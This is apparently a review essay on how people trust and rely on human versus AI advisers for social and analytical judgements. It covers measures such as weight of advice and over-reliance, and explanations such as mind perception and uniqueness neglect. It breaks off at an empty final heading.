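# Trust in human and AI helpers on social tasks, and how people's view of their own ability affects reliance

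## What trust and reliance mean and how they are measured

People who get help with a judgement have to decide how closely to follow it. Engineers and psychologists have studied that decision for decades, first with autopilots and factory controllers, then with statistical forecasts, and now with chatbots that run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text. Most of this research is about trust and reliance, two words that people use almost interchangeably in everyday speech.

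Researchers separate trust, choice of helper and reliance because one doesn't always follow from another. Suppose Dana gets a message from a colleague that reads, in full, "Fine. Do it your way." She can't tell whether he is angry or just busy, so she considers asking a friend who knows them both, or a chatbot. Trust is her expectation that a helper will read the message well. Choice of helper is which one she asks. Reliance is what she does with the answer, such as writing an apology because the helper thought the colleague was angry. Dana may think her friend is much better at reading people and still ask the chatbot because it is eleven at night. She may also have little trust in the chatbot's reading and send the apology anyway. Her self-confidence, or belief in her own ability at this particular task, matters too, because she wouldn't ask anyone if she were sure she could read her colleague.

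### Trust as an attitude

The dominant definition of trust in research on machines comes from a 2004 review by Lee and See, which drew on studies of people as well as of autopilots and industrial control systems. *Trust in automation* defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person faces uncertainty and could lose something. The agent can be a machine or another person. Dana would not need to trust anyone if she could look up her colleague's mood, or if misjudging it had no consequences.

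Lee and See defined trust as an attitude, but other researchers had defined it differently. In the most widely used definition of trust between people, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman gave in 1995, trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to what someone else does, which is closer to an intention. Others had defined it as the risky behaviour itself. Lee and See preferred a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this model, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Separating the two lets researchers study whether people follow advice they distrust, which they couldn't do if they defined trust as following advice.

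Lee and See also describe three bases for trust in a machine. Performance is what the machine does, including its track record. Process is how it works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it. They matched these to Mayer and colleagues' three bases for trust in people. Performance corresponds to ability, process to integrity (keeping to principles the other person finds acceptable), and purpose to benevolence (meaning well by the other person).

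Ability applies easily to both helpers, since Dana can ask how often her friend and the chatbot have each read people correctly. For the chatbot, integrity becomes the question of whether its method is any good for reading moods, and Dana probably has only a vague idea of that. Benevolence fits the chatbot least well. Her friend wants things to go well for her, but the chatbot's purpose is whatever the company behind it intended, which she has to guess. So people who report more trust in a friend than in a chatbot may not be rating the friend as more skilled.

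Calibration is the match between trust and what the helper can do. Lee and See called trust that exceeds the helper's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also described specificity, the degree to which people trust particular functions of a machine separately. Someone who trusts a chatbot with a letter to a grieving relative only because they trust it with a spreadsheet has trust of low specificity.

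### Socially demanding tasks

A task is socially demanding when success depends on understanding, judging or responding to people's feelings, intentions or relationships. The usual contrast is with analytical tasks, which people see as a matter of calculation or measurable fact. In most experiments, the two kinds of task differ in what participants think they require. The method a program uses may not differ, since a program that labels the tone of a message is also calculating.

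The best-known laboratory social task is probably the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test. Participants look at photographs of the area around a person's eyes and choose which of four words best describes what that person is thinking or feeling. In other experiments, participants forecast romantic attraction, make predictions about speed-dating couples, or reply to someone in distress.

Phillips, Weidemann and colleagues (2025) used the same material for both kinds of task in *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*. They showed 177 people in Australia the same 24 faces twice, asking once for the person's age and once for how trustworthy the person looked, from 0 to 100. Participants largely agreed with one another on age (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement) but barely agreed on trustworthiness (0.20), which had no right answer to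 check them against. The answer key for the eyes test records what judges agreed on, which may not be what the people in the photographs felt. This shortage of right answers is a problem for nearly every measure of good and bad reliance.

### Questionnaires, choices and games

In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) sorted measures of trust into self-report, behaviour and physiological signals such as skin conductance. Self-report is the most common. Participants rate their agreement with statements, often from 1 to 7, and the researcher averages the ratings.

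Averaging the answers to a trust questionnaire hides how much its statements vary. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, give two examples from research on trust in people. One is "I am willing to let my partner make decisions for me", which concerns a particular partner and comes close to an intention. The other concerns whether the respondent usually trusts people until they give cause for doubt, which is a general trait of the respondent. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* criticizes many questionnaires for mixing up trust as an attitude with trust as an intention. Respondents also have to remember how they felt, and *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* lists recall bias among the weaknesses of questionnaires, along with an imperfect match between answers and behavior.

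Researchers can instead observe which adviser people choose. In *Good advice is beyond all price* (Hertz and Wiese, 2019), participants chose a human, a robot or a computer to advise them on a social or an analytical task. Some chose before learning which task they would get and others chose afterwards, so a difference between the groups would show that people match the adviser to the task. A choice shows which adviser someone prefers but not how strongly, so a participant who slightly prefers the human counts the same as one who would never ask a computer.

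The alternatives also matter. Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human's judgement over a machine's, and algorithm appreciation is the reverse. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) coined the second term in *Algorithm appreciation* and found that people gave advice more weight when they thought an algorithm had produced it. The effect weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Preferring a machine to a stranger is different from preferring it to oneself, and a single experiment seldom measures both.

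Economists contributed the trust game. In its standard form, one player receives a sum, say 10 dollars, and may send any part of it to a second player. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player returns as much or as little as he likes. If the first player sends 6 dollars, the second gets 18; if he returns 9, the first player ends with 13 and has gained by trusting. Li and colleagues argue for such games on the grounds that they involve real decisions and give participants less room to present themselves in a good light. But the amount sent doesn't reflect trust alone, because generous people send money without expecting it back, and cautious people keep it even when they think well of their partner. When the second player is a computer, it also has no use for the money. Finally, Dana wanted advice, which nobody in the game gives.

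Compliance is a measure closer to Dana's situation. The participant answers a question, sees advice that conflicts with the answer, and either switches or stays. Without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether the advice changed the participant's mind. If Dana already thought her colleague was angry and the chatbot agreed, her apology is no evidence that she relied on it. Even with a first answer on record, the measure can't distinguish someone who switches out of deep trust from someone who switches out of indifference.

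Compliance also differs from delegating a task before seeing the helper's answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to measure both in the same people, in a trivia tournament with 23 experienced human players and 16 AI systems. Teams chose their AI teammates in a draft. In one phase, they could let a teammate answer on its own or mute it. In a later phase, they gave their own answer, saw suggestions from both AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Muted teammates still offered suggestions in this phase. A team could therefore sensibly refuse to let a system answer alone but still use its knowledge, and a single trust rating would not show this combination.

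### The judge-advisor design and the weight of advice

For judgements on a numerical scale, researchers mostly use the judge-advisor design. The participant, or judge, makes an estimate. The judge then sees an adviser's estimate. Finally the judge gives a second estimate, which may be the same as the first. The measure of reliance is the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the advice that the judge moves:

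weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a judge rates a face 40 out of 100 for trustworthiness, sees that the adviser rated it 60, and changes the rating to 48. The judge has moved 8 of the 20 points toward the adviser's rating, so the weight of advice is 8/20, or 0.4. The weight is 0 if the judge ignores the advice and 1 if the judge adopts it fully.

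Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39, meaning that people moved 39% of the way from their own estimate to the adviser's. They compare this with 0.5, because the average of two independent estimates usually beats either one, and conclude that people rely too much on themselves. That benchmark is fair if the adviser is about as good as the person being advised, but it is too low for a much better adviser and too high for a very poor one. Participants moved 32% of the way when the adviser's description suggested poor advice and 48% when it suggested good advice. Bailey and colleagues detected no separate effect of the adviser's actual accuracy.

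Reporting only the average weight people give to advice can hide how they use it. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, explain that a mean of 0.3 could come from a judge who always moves 30% of the way toward the advice, or from one who ignores it seven times in ten and adopts it fully the other three. Soll and Larrick had earlier found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1, so mixtures of this kind do occur.

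The formula has arithmetic problems as well. When the first estimate equals the advice, the denominator is zero, and Phillips and colleagues had to drop such trials (2.6% of the age estimates and 1.0% of the trustworthiness estimates). When the two are close, small changes produce absurd weights. For example, a judge who goes from 59 to 62 after advice of 60 gets a weight of 3. Some judges move away from the advice, and researchers typically record this as zero, which Bailey and colleagues acknowledge biases the average towards showing that people take advice.

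Studies disagree about how much weight people give advice on social judgements, even when they don't compare human and AI advisers. When Phillips and colleagues had people judge faces using advice with no stated source, the average weight on the advice was 0.54 for age and 0.39 for trustworthiness. Bailey and colleagues had found the opposite pattern across studies with neutrally described advisers, where people moved 55% of the way towards the advice on subjective or uncertain estimates and 35% on objective ones. The face experiment is the cleaner comparison because the same people judged the same pictures, but it covers just one kind of social judgement. A low weight on trustworthiness isn't obviously an error, since without a right answer, no one can measure whether keeping one's own opinion made the judgement less accurate.

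### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

When a task has right answers, researchers can test whether people rely on help when they should. Appropriate reliance means accepting help when it is better than one's own judgement and refusing it when it is worse. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice.

The counts below are from an invented example. One person answers 100 two-option questions, such as whether the writer of a message is angry, first alone and then again after seeing advice.

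| First answer | Advice | Questions | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Alone, this person gets 60 questions right and the adviser gets 80. Together they get 68. They first disagreed on 40 questions, and the person switched to the adviser's answer on 16 of them, or 40%. The person's final answer matches the advice on 76 questions, but that number overstates reliance because the two had agreed from the start on 60 of those.

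*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found no settled way to measure over-reliance. Under what the paper calls the traditional view, over-reliance is any wrong final answer that matches wrong advice. In this example, the advice was wrong 20 times and the person ended up wrong on 14 of those, so the rate is 70%. A narrower measure counts only cases in which the person started out right and switched to the wrong answer after wrong advice. That happened in 4 of the 10 cases where the person was initially right and the adviser wrong, or 40%. The formula in the paper's appendix divides the same 4 cases by all 40 in which the person and the adviser initially disagreed, which gives 10%. Under-reliance ranges from 22.5% (18 of the 80 times the advice was right) to 60% (18 of the 30 times the person was initially wrong and the adviser right).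 Each figure is correct under its own definition, so comparing two percentages requires checking what the researchers divided by.

Two ratios make the pattern clearer. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses both, taking them from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched when they were wrong and the advice was right. Our imaginary participant did so in 12 of 30 cases, or 40%. Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept their answer when they were right and the advice was wrong. The participant did so in 6 of 10 cases, or 60%. They were mainly too stubborn, losing 18 questions by refusing good advice and 4 by accepting bad advice.

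Someone who followed the adviser every time would have scored 80, well above 68, but with a relative self-reliance of zero. Getting good results is different from telling right advice from wrong, so final accuracy, the measure that the experiments in this review used most often, is not a measure of appropriate reliance.

Both ratios leave out the bottom row of the table, where the person and the adviser were both wrong, because nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect in those cases. It may well have, since agreement from a helper can entrench a mistake. In the trivia tournament, Gor and colleagues put under-reliance, meaning missed chances to use a correct AI suggestion, at 3.9% overall and cases of AI misleading a team at 1.7%. When one of the two AI teammates backed a team's wrong answer, under-reliance rose to 64.5%.

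These measures need a right answer and a clear moment of decision. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that conversations with chatbots often have neither. Someone who talks through a quarrel with a chatbot for half an hour might take away some phrases, a way of framing the quarrel, and part of one suggestion. There may be no fact about what she should have done, a difficulty that *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also raises for personal and moral advice generally. Ibrahim and colleagues propose to look at outcomes instead, and to call it over-reliance when a person relied on the chatbot and did not get the result she wanted. Researchers can measure this, but social outcomes also depend on other people. Dana might follow excellent advice and still get a bad result because her colleague is in a bad mood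 for unrelated reasons. A measure that attributes every outcome to the advice will therefore be noisy.

### Low trust, high reliance

Trust is only loosely related to reliance, so a trust questionnaire can't replace measuring what people do. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* reports that the two generally rise together, though by amounts that vary widely, and that workload and risk also affect whether people use a machine. In an experiment on fact-checking with AI help, *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between stated trust and following the advice, so differences in trust account for about 18% of the differences in behaviour. But the same paper reports negative correlations, between −0.17 and −0.35, within each of three experimental conditions, which is a reason not to rely on the pooled figure.

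Trust and reliance sometimes differ for practical reasons. Lee and See pointed out that an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so is more trouble than it is worth. People also rely on a helper they doubt when it is the easier one to use. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students criticised AI for made-up facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more but consulted them less, because approaching an expert has social drawbacks that opening a chatbot does not. Greater trust in the experts would have done little to make the students consult them more.

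The other main reason is how people see their own ability. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students answered 30 hard questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser that was in fact a language model, GPT-4.5. For one group, the model argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students saw the correct answer after every conversation. In the fifth, the model argued against the student's original answer, and 61% of the group still adopted the model's answer. When asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, the group gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7.

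The design explains a good part of this. The experimenters had picked the fifth question because the student felt unsure about it. Across all groups, average confidence in the original answer was 21%, compared with 91% for the first four questions. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% of students would have switched by chance alone, so the model's influence was smaller than the 61% suggests, though still clear. On the fourth question, where students felt confident, only 35% of those who disagreed with the same discredited model switched to its answer. These were science puzzles, not social tasks, but a student who thinks poorly of the adviser and has even less confidence in her own answer has some reason to switch. Human-factors researchers have long handled such cases by subtracting self-confidence from trust in the machine.

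## Human and machine advisers compared on social and analytical tasks

To subtract self-confidence from trust in a helper, researchers need to measure that trust, which depends on the task. An experiment that compares a human with a computer on only one task can't show how trust varies by task. If participants prefer the human's reading of a face, they may think humans are better at reading faces, or they may want human help with everything. Researchers can tell which by varying both the helper and the task and checking whether the preference changes from task to task.

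### Choosing an adviser and following the advice

*Trust in Automated Agents Is Modulated by the Combined Influence of Agent and Task Type* (Smith, Allaham and Wiese, 2016) compared advice from a human, an avatar and a computer. Participants judged emotions from pictures of people's eyes or did arithmetic. Their trust depended on the expertise they expected each adviser to have at the task, and they did not trust the human more overall. However, judgments of emotion can't be checked the way sums can, so participants may have wanted a human for any question whose answer was a matter of opinion, social or not.

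In *Good advice is beyond all price*, participants picked their own adviser. Those who had to pick before they knew the task chose the human more often than the robot or the computer. A person can probably do some arithmetic and infer some of what others are thinking, so the human was a sensible choice when either task might come up, even for participants who did not like humans better. Participants who knew the task first matched the adviser to it, in line with stereotypes about people and machines. But how often participants then followed the advice did not generally depend on how well the adviser suited the task.

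This gap matters because software often offers unrequested advice. Even if Dana would rather ask her friend about the curt message, we can infer little from that about what she would do with a chatbot's interpretation already on her screen.

Part of the gap may arise because participants chose their own adviser. People who knew they would be reading emotions and still picked the computer presumably thought better of computers than most people do, so their compliance is weak evidence of how others would behave. Participants who chose before learning the task avoid this problem, because the experimenters assigned the task afterwards. The researchers had expected those who picked the human to follow the advice more on the social task than on the analytical one, but the overall result offers little support for this.

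Another possibility is that people who have seen the advice judge the advice itself and pay less attention to where it came from. In *Whose Advice Counts More*, Mesbah, Tauchert and Buxmann (2021) played participants recordings of someone shaking a box of Tic Tacs and asked how many sweets were inside. Participants then saw an estimate from an expert, described either as a person with perfect pitch or as an AI trained for the job. When the estimate was within three sweets of their own, participants gave the AI's advice more weight than the human's. When it was at least seven sweets away, they gave both equal weight. The task is very different from reading a colleague's mood, but the result shows that a preference between advisers can disappear when the advice is far enough from a person's own estimate.

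### How objective a task seems

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, argued that people's trust in algorithms depends on how objective a task seems. They defined an objective task as one that involves facts people can count or measure, and a subjective task as one that is open to interpretation and based on opinion or intuition. This distinction is close but not identical to the one between analytical and social tasks, since picking a film is subjective but not very social. Castelo and colleagues ran four online laboratory studies with more than 1,400 participants and two field studies with more than 56,000.

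One field study used four Facebook advertisements, which offered dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), the researchers' own summary, reports the click rates. For dating advice, 2.1% of people clicked on the human's advertisement and 0.5% on the algorithm's. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%, which the researchers treat as equal. The fourfold difference for dating is large, and people were responding to real advertisements with no experimenter to please. But a click is a very small commitment, and it shows interest in an adviser, not willingness to follow the advice. Facebook also influences who sees an advertisement, so the four audiences may have differed.

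Dating and finance differ in many ways besides objectivity, so the researchers also kept the task fixed and changed its description. In the other field study, they ran two ads for algorithmic dating advice, a plain one and one with a line saying that studies show objective, quantifiable data are the best way to choose a date. People were more likely to click on the second ad, according to Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020).

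In a laboratory experiment on forecasting a stock index, some participants read that stock prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive them. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 with the first description and 0.22 with the second. Among participants who were also told that algorithms can make art and music and understand emotions, reliance was 0.40 and 0.36, so the gap nearly disappeared. Castelo and colleagues take this as evidence that people rely less on machines because they see them as lacking emotional abilities, though there are other explanations.

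I find it hard to square these results with any fixed list of social tasks that people refuse to give to machines.

 The same forecast became more or less suitable for an algorithm within a paragraph of reading.

The topic alone doesn't determine whether people accept a machine, either. In *We and It*, Chugunova and Sele (2020) reviewed 118 experiments and concluded that people accept machines in settings they see as analytical or objective and resist them in social or moral ones. But one field experiment in their review concerned sales calls for financial services. Facebook users hardly distinguished between human and algorithm on that subject, but a sales call is also a social encounter. Chatbots that did not disclose that they were machines sold about as much as experienced sales staff. When they disclosed it at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers who knew they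 had spoken to a chatbot called it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although the call data showed no difference in performance.

### Judging workers and job applicants

Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, studied decisions that a manager or an algorithm makes about someone else, rather than advice. In September 2016, 228 people in the United States each read about one of four workplace decisions. Two called for what Lee termed mechanical skills (assigning factory maintenance and calling café staff in for shifts), and two called for human skills (selecting job applicants for interview and evaluating call-centre workers from the content and tone of their calls). Lee had checked this division with a separate group of 21 people, who thought algorithms would do slightly better at the first pair and human managers better at the second.

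Participants rated how much they trusted the manager or the algorithm to make good decisions, from 1 (no trust at all) to 7 (extreme trust).

| Decision | Trust in manager | Trust in algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning maintenance work | 5.33 | 5.52 |
| Scheduling shifts | 3.66 | 3.29 |
| Selecting applicants | 5.37 | 3.55 |
| Evaluating call-centre workers | 5.00 | 2.48 |

The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be chance. Those in the last two are very large by the standards of psychology, at roughly 1.3 and 2.0 standard deviations, calculated from Lee's test statistics. Fairness ratings followed the same pattern. Lee had predicted that the algorithm would seem fairer on the tasks with the most room for bias, because an algorithm would not favour particular people. But participants rated the manager's evaluation of call-centre workers 6.11 out of 7 for fairness and the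 algorithm's 3.39.

Participants' written reasons suggest that they held the manager and the algorithm to different standards. Many trusted the manager because hiring or evaluating people was the manager's job, and they assumed that someone in that position was qualified. They didn't assume this of the algorithm, and questioned whether it could do the work at all. One worried that an applicant "could have a great resume but not hit the key phrases". So some of the extra trust in the manager came from the manager's role, and a human stranger without that role might not have received it.

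Only about 30 people rated each version of each decision, and they were reading about an imaginary worker. They didn't have to accept or refuse anything, so the ratings measure trust, not reliance. The ratings are also ten years old. Lee defined an algorithm for participants as a process or set of rules that a computer follows, which in 2016 probably made them think of keyword filters. Someone who has since asked a chatbot to explain the tone of an email might answer differently.

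### Forecasting romantic attraction

The best counter-evidence comes from Logg and colleagues, who chose romantic attraction because it was the most subjective topic they could think of. They gave 286 people a description of a man, Mike, or a woman, Julia, along with a photograph of a possible date. Participants predicted, from 1 to 100, how attractive and how funny Mike or Julia would find this person, and how much they would enjoy dinner together. They could then revise their predictions after seeing advice, which was the average of 48 earlier participants' forecasts. Everyone judging the same person saw the same numbers, but half read that 48 people had made the estimates and half read that an algorithm had.

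In the romance experiment, participants moved 38% of the way to the algorithm's advice and 26% of the way to the people's, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. The algorithm's advantage was about the same, 0.42 standard deviations, in another experiment in which 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. Logg and colleagues also described the romance experiment to 119 researchers and asked them to predict the outcome. On average, the researchers predicted the opposite, that participants would give the human advice more weight, by 14 percentage points.

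People may favour an algorithm's forecast of attraction but ignore its advertisement for dating advice partly because the human alternatives differ. The 48 people were anonymous, had no claim to expertise and knew no more about Mike than the participant did. A human dating adviser sounds like someone with experience, and Lee's managers had a job title. People may rank a skilled human above an algorithm and an algorithm above a crowd of strangers. The form of the task may matter too, because rating someone's sense of humour out of 100 makes it look measurable, and Castelo and colleagues found that people accept algorithms more readily when a task looks measurable.

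The measures also differ in whether people could choose to seek advice or were simply shown it, a difference that mattered in *Good advice is beyond all price*. Facebook users could scroll past the algorithm, while participants in the romance experiment were shown its forecast. People may avoid a machine when they are looking for social help and still use its answer once they have it. This would explain much of the difference in results, but not the stock-index experiment, where describing the task as intuitive lowered reliance on the algorithm. To settle the question, an experiment would have to test the same advisers on the same social task, both when people choose whether to seek advice and when they are shown it.

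Logg and colleagues did test choice between advisers, but only on analytical tasks. In one experiment, the task was to estimate where an American state ranked by number of airline passengers, and 403 people chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. Of those choosing between an algorithm and another participant, 88% picked the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm and themselves. Both groups had about the same confidence in the algorithm, but participants had more confidence in themselves than in another participant.

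That experiment doesn't show how the comparison would go on a social task. Most people have no particular opinion of their skill at ranking states by air traffic, but they have spent their lives reading other people, so their preference for their own judgement could easily be stronger on social tasks. A further experiment gives some reason to expect this. In it, 70 national security professionals gave less weight to advice from any source than 301 members of the public did, and discounting advice from an algorithm made their forecasts of political and business events less accurate.

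### Studies from 2025 and 2026

All of these experiments with social tasks predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Before then, few participants could have had a conversation with a capable machine. Newer studies vary some of the same factors, but none discussed here compares a human with a language model on both a social and an analytical task, as Smith, Allaham and Wiese did with their advisers.

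*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reports a preregistered online experiment in which participants evaluated answers to objective and subjective economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. This is evidence against a general dislike of machine answers, but weaker evidence against a dislike of machines in social matters, because a subjective question about economics asks for an opinion and doesn't require understanding another person.

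Matej Hrkalovic, Dudzik and colleagues (2026), in *User Reliance on AI Support for Collaborative Partner Selection*, asked 397 people in the United Kingdom to design an ideal partner for two joint tasks by distributing points across four traits: sociability, attractiveness, trustworthiness and competence. One task was a trust game in which money grew by 20% when one player sent it to the other, so trustworthiness mattered most. In the other, the partners solved problems from an intelligence test, so competence mattered most. Participants made a first profile, saw advice that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had generated beforehand, and then made a final profile. Some saw only a recommended profile, some also saw an explanation, and some saw information about which traits mattered, without numbers.

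Depending on the task and the form of advice, between 56% and 73% of participants were classed as not relying on the advice. Among those given only a recommendation, 29% relied on it in the trust game and 27% in the intelligence task, so people were about as likely to rely on the AI when looking for a trustworthy partner as when looking for a clever one. The gap was wider among those given only information, with 32% relying on it in the trust game and 44% in the intelligence task. The study had no human adviser, so the low figures may reflect reluctance to take anybody's advice about partners.

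On average, participants rated the AI's social skill between 4.4 and 5.0 out of 7, depending on the form of advice, and its intelligence between 5.2 and 5.8. People who thought it more intelligent were more likely to rely on it in both tasks, with a standardized coefficient of 0.42 in the intelligence task, where 0 means no relationship. People who thought it more socially skilled were less likely to rely on it in the trust game (−0.35). The coefficient for social skill in the intelligence task was also negative (−0.17) but could easily be due to chance.

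Matej Hrkalovic and colleagues suggest that a machine that appears socially skilled seems more like a human, which makes people less willing to defer to it. I put limited weight on the negative figure.

This result comes from a model that holds perceived intelligence constant, but the explanations that made the AI seem more intelligent also made it seem more socially skilled, so the effects of the two ratings are hard to separate. The measure of reliance is also rough. Participants counted as relying on the recommendation if they changed their profile and ended close enough to the recommended one, even if they had started nearby and barely moved.

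The finding about intelligence is more robust. People's ratings of trust in the AI closely matched their ratings of its intelligence, even when they were looking for a trustworthy partner. The two ratings correlated at 0.92 in one task and 0.94 in the other, so the researchers could not tell them apart and dropped trust from the analysis.

An analytical task provides some support for the negative effect of seeming human. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* describes four experiments by Sidney Scott-Sharoni, who expected people to listen to AI agents they liked. In the first, participants answered trivia questions, saw an AI's response and decided whether to change their answers. The more humanlike they found the agent, the less they changed their answers. Castelo and colleagues had found that reading about algorithms' emotional abilities made people rely on them more for a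 task described as intuitive. Their participants learned what algorithms in general can do, while Scott-Sharoni's reacted to one agent's manner, and a friendly manner is not evidence that an agent knows the answer.

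## Why people expect machines to do badly at social tasks

Castelo and colleagues thought people relied less on algorithms for intuitive tasks because machines seemed to lack emotional abilities. Other psychologists have offered other explanations. Suppose Dana would rather not ask the chatbot about her colleague's curt message. She may think that something without feelings can't understand anger. She may think the chatbot would read the message as if any office worker had sent it, when she knows this colleague is always curt. Or she may feel that a machine shouldn't settle a matter between two people, since it doesn't care how things turn out and won't be held responsible for bad advice.

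These beliefs call for different remedies. If Dana doubts that the chatbot has feelings, a warmer and more humanlike chatbot should persuade her to use it. If she thinks it ignores what is particular about her colleague, showing it his earlier messages should help, but changing its manner shouldn't. If she objects to a machine making the decision, neither change would help much, though she might still take its advice and decide for herself. She may also expect the chatbot to be wrong more often than her friend. This is hard to rule out, because participants who prefer a human seldom know how accurate either helper is.

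### Thinking without feeling

The standard account of mind perception, or how people judge what mental abilities something has, comes from Gray, Gray and Wegner's *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007). They collected 2,399 online surveys about 13 characters, including adults, children, animals, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. In each survey, the respondent compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on a single question, such as which of the two was more able to feel pain.

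The 18 abilities in the surveys fell into two groups, which Gray and colleagues called experience and agency. Experience covers hunger, pain, fear, joy, pride and other feelings. Agency covers self-control, planning, memory, thought, communication, morality and emotion recognition. Experience accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings and agency for another 8%.

People credit machines with some agency and almost no experience. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) had participants rate the agency and experience of either a government supercomputer or a human parole board from 1 to 5. The supercomputer scored 2.73 for agency and 1.20 for experience, and the board scored 3.88 and 3.70.

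These ratings would explain why people want a human for social tasks if those tasks need feeling. But recognising emotions belongs to agency, along with memory and planning. Someone who followed this division strictly would let a machine work out whether a colleague is angry and turn it down only for tasks like offering sympathy. Participants in *Good advice is beyond all price* who knew they would be reading emotions still tended to pick the human. Perhaps they thought that one has to have felt anger to recognise it, but the surveys don't test that.

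The division into two groups is also disputed. Bownds (2017) quotes the abstract of a paper that calls it premature and reports four studies in which abilities fell into three groups, related to the body, the heart and the mind. Each group mixed experience with agency. A low score for experience is also a crude measure of fitness for social tasks, because it includes hunger, which is irrelevant to tasks such as interpreting an email.

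Waytz and Norton (2014), in *Botsourcing and Outsourcing*, tested whether these beliefs affect which jobs people would give to robots. They asked 103 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, how comfortable they would be if robots took over that work. On a scale from 1 to 7, the workers were less comfortable with robots doing tasks that involved feeling (an average of 2.57) than tasks that involved thinking (3.17). Both averages are below the midpoint, so the workers didn't welcome robots for either kind of task.

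In another experiment, Waytz and Norton kept the jobs the same and changed the descriptions. Fifty-four people read about six occupations, including heart surgeon, accountant and translator. For half of the participants, the description of a heart surgeon's work stressed emotion, and for the other half it stressed thought. Comfort with a robot averaged 4.01 for jobs described in terms of thought and 3.34 for jobs described in terms of emotion. As with Castelo and colleagues' stock index, changing only the description affected people's responses.

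People hold similar beliefs about groups of humans. Waytz and Norton asked 164 Americans to imagine running a company that had to send jobs abroad. Participants rated the English as more robotic than the Irish. When asked which jobs they would send to each country, on a scale from 1 (definitely thinking jobs) to 7 (definitely feeling jobs), they averaged 3.36 for England and 4.57 for Ireland. So people seem to match jobs to stereotypes about coldness and warmth, and machines are an extreme case. However, none of the participants had to work with a robot, and discomfort at being replaced by one may have as much to do with losing wages as with beliefs about robots' minds.

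### Treating everyone alike

Uniqueness neglect is the worry that a machine will overlook what is particular about a person. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) proposed it to explain why people in their experiments were reluctant to use medical care from an AI, in both real and hypothetical choices. A patient may accept that a program diagnoses most people correctly but doubt that it will do so for him, because he thinks his case is different.

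Participants who saw themselves as more unique resisted the AI more. The resistance disappeared when Longoni and colleagues described the AI's care as personalized, and also when the care was for somebody else. A general belief that machines lack feeling doesn't easily explain either result, because personalizing care doesn't give a machine feelings, and other patients presumably deserve compassion too.

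The difference between care for oneself and care for others may help explain the puzzle about romance. The Facebook advertisements offered people advice on their own love lives, while Logg and colleagues' participants were forecasting whom Mike or Julia would like. People may see themselves as exceptions but Mike as fairly typical. Lee's study of workplace decisions fits this explanation less well, because participants distrusted the hiring algorithm even though the applicant was someone else. The participant who mentioned key phrases was worried about the applicant's uniqueness.

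Longoni and colleagues studied medical care and did not test social advice. The worry ought to be greater for social advice, because so much depends on the history between two people. Their explanation may also fit chatbots less well than it fits older medical software, since Dana can type in as much about her colleague as she likes. Later researchers have combined the need for personal treatment with perceived capability to predict when people will prefer AI.

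Two of the same researchers later helped develop a different explanation. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) argued that people resist medical AI partly because it seems to be a black box, a system whose workings they can't follow. People also believe they understand how human doctors reach decisions, but Cadario and colleagues found that this understanding is largely an illusion. Similarly, if Dana's friend says the message "just sounds angry", Dana may feel she has heard a reason, although she knows no more about how her friend reached that view than about how the chatbot reached its answer.

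People also raise this concern in their own words. For *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, Inie (2024) had more than 450 people from over 30 countries choose between two imaginary AI products at a time and explain their choices. Inie sorted about 3,000 written answers into four lines of reasoning, including one about black boxes and another Inie named human favoritism. Both products in every pair were AI systems, so the survey can't show how much either line of reasoning would matter if one option were a person.

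### Decisions people want to keep from machines

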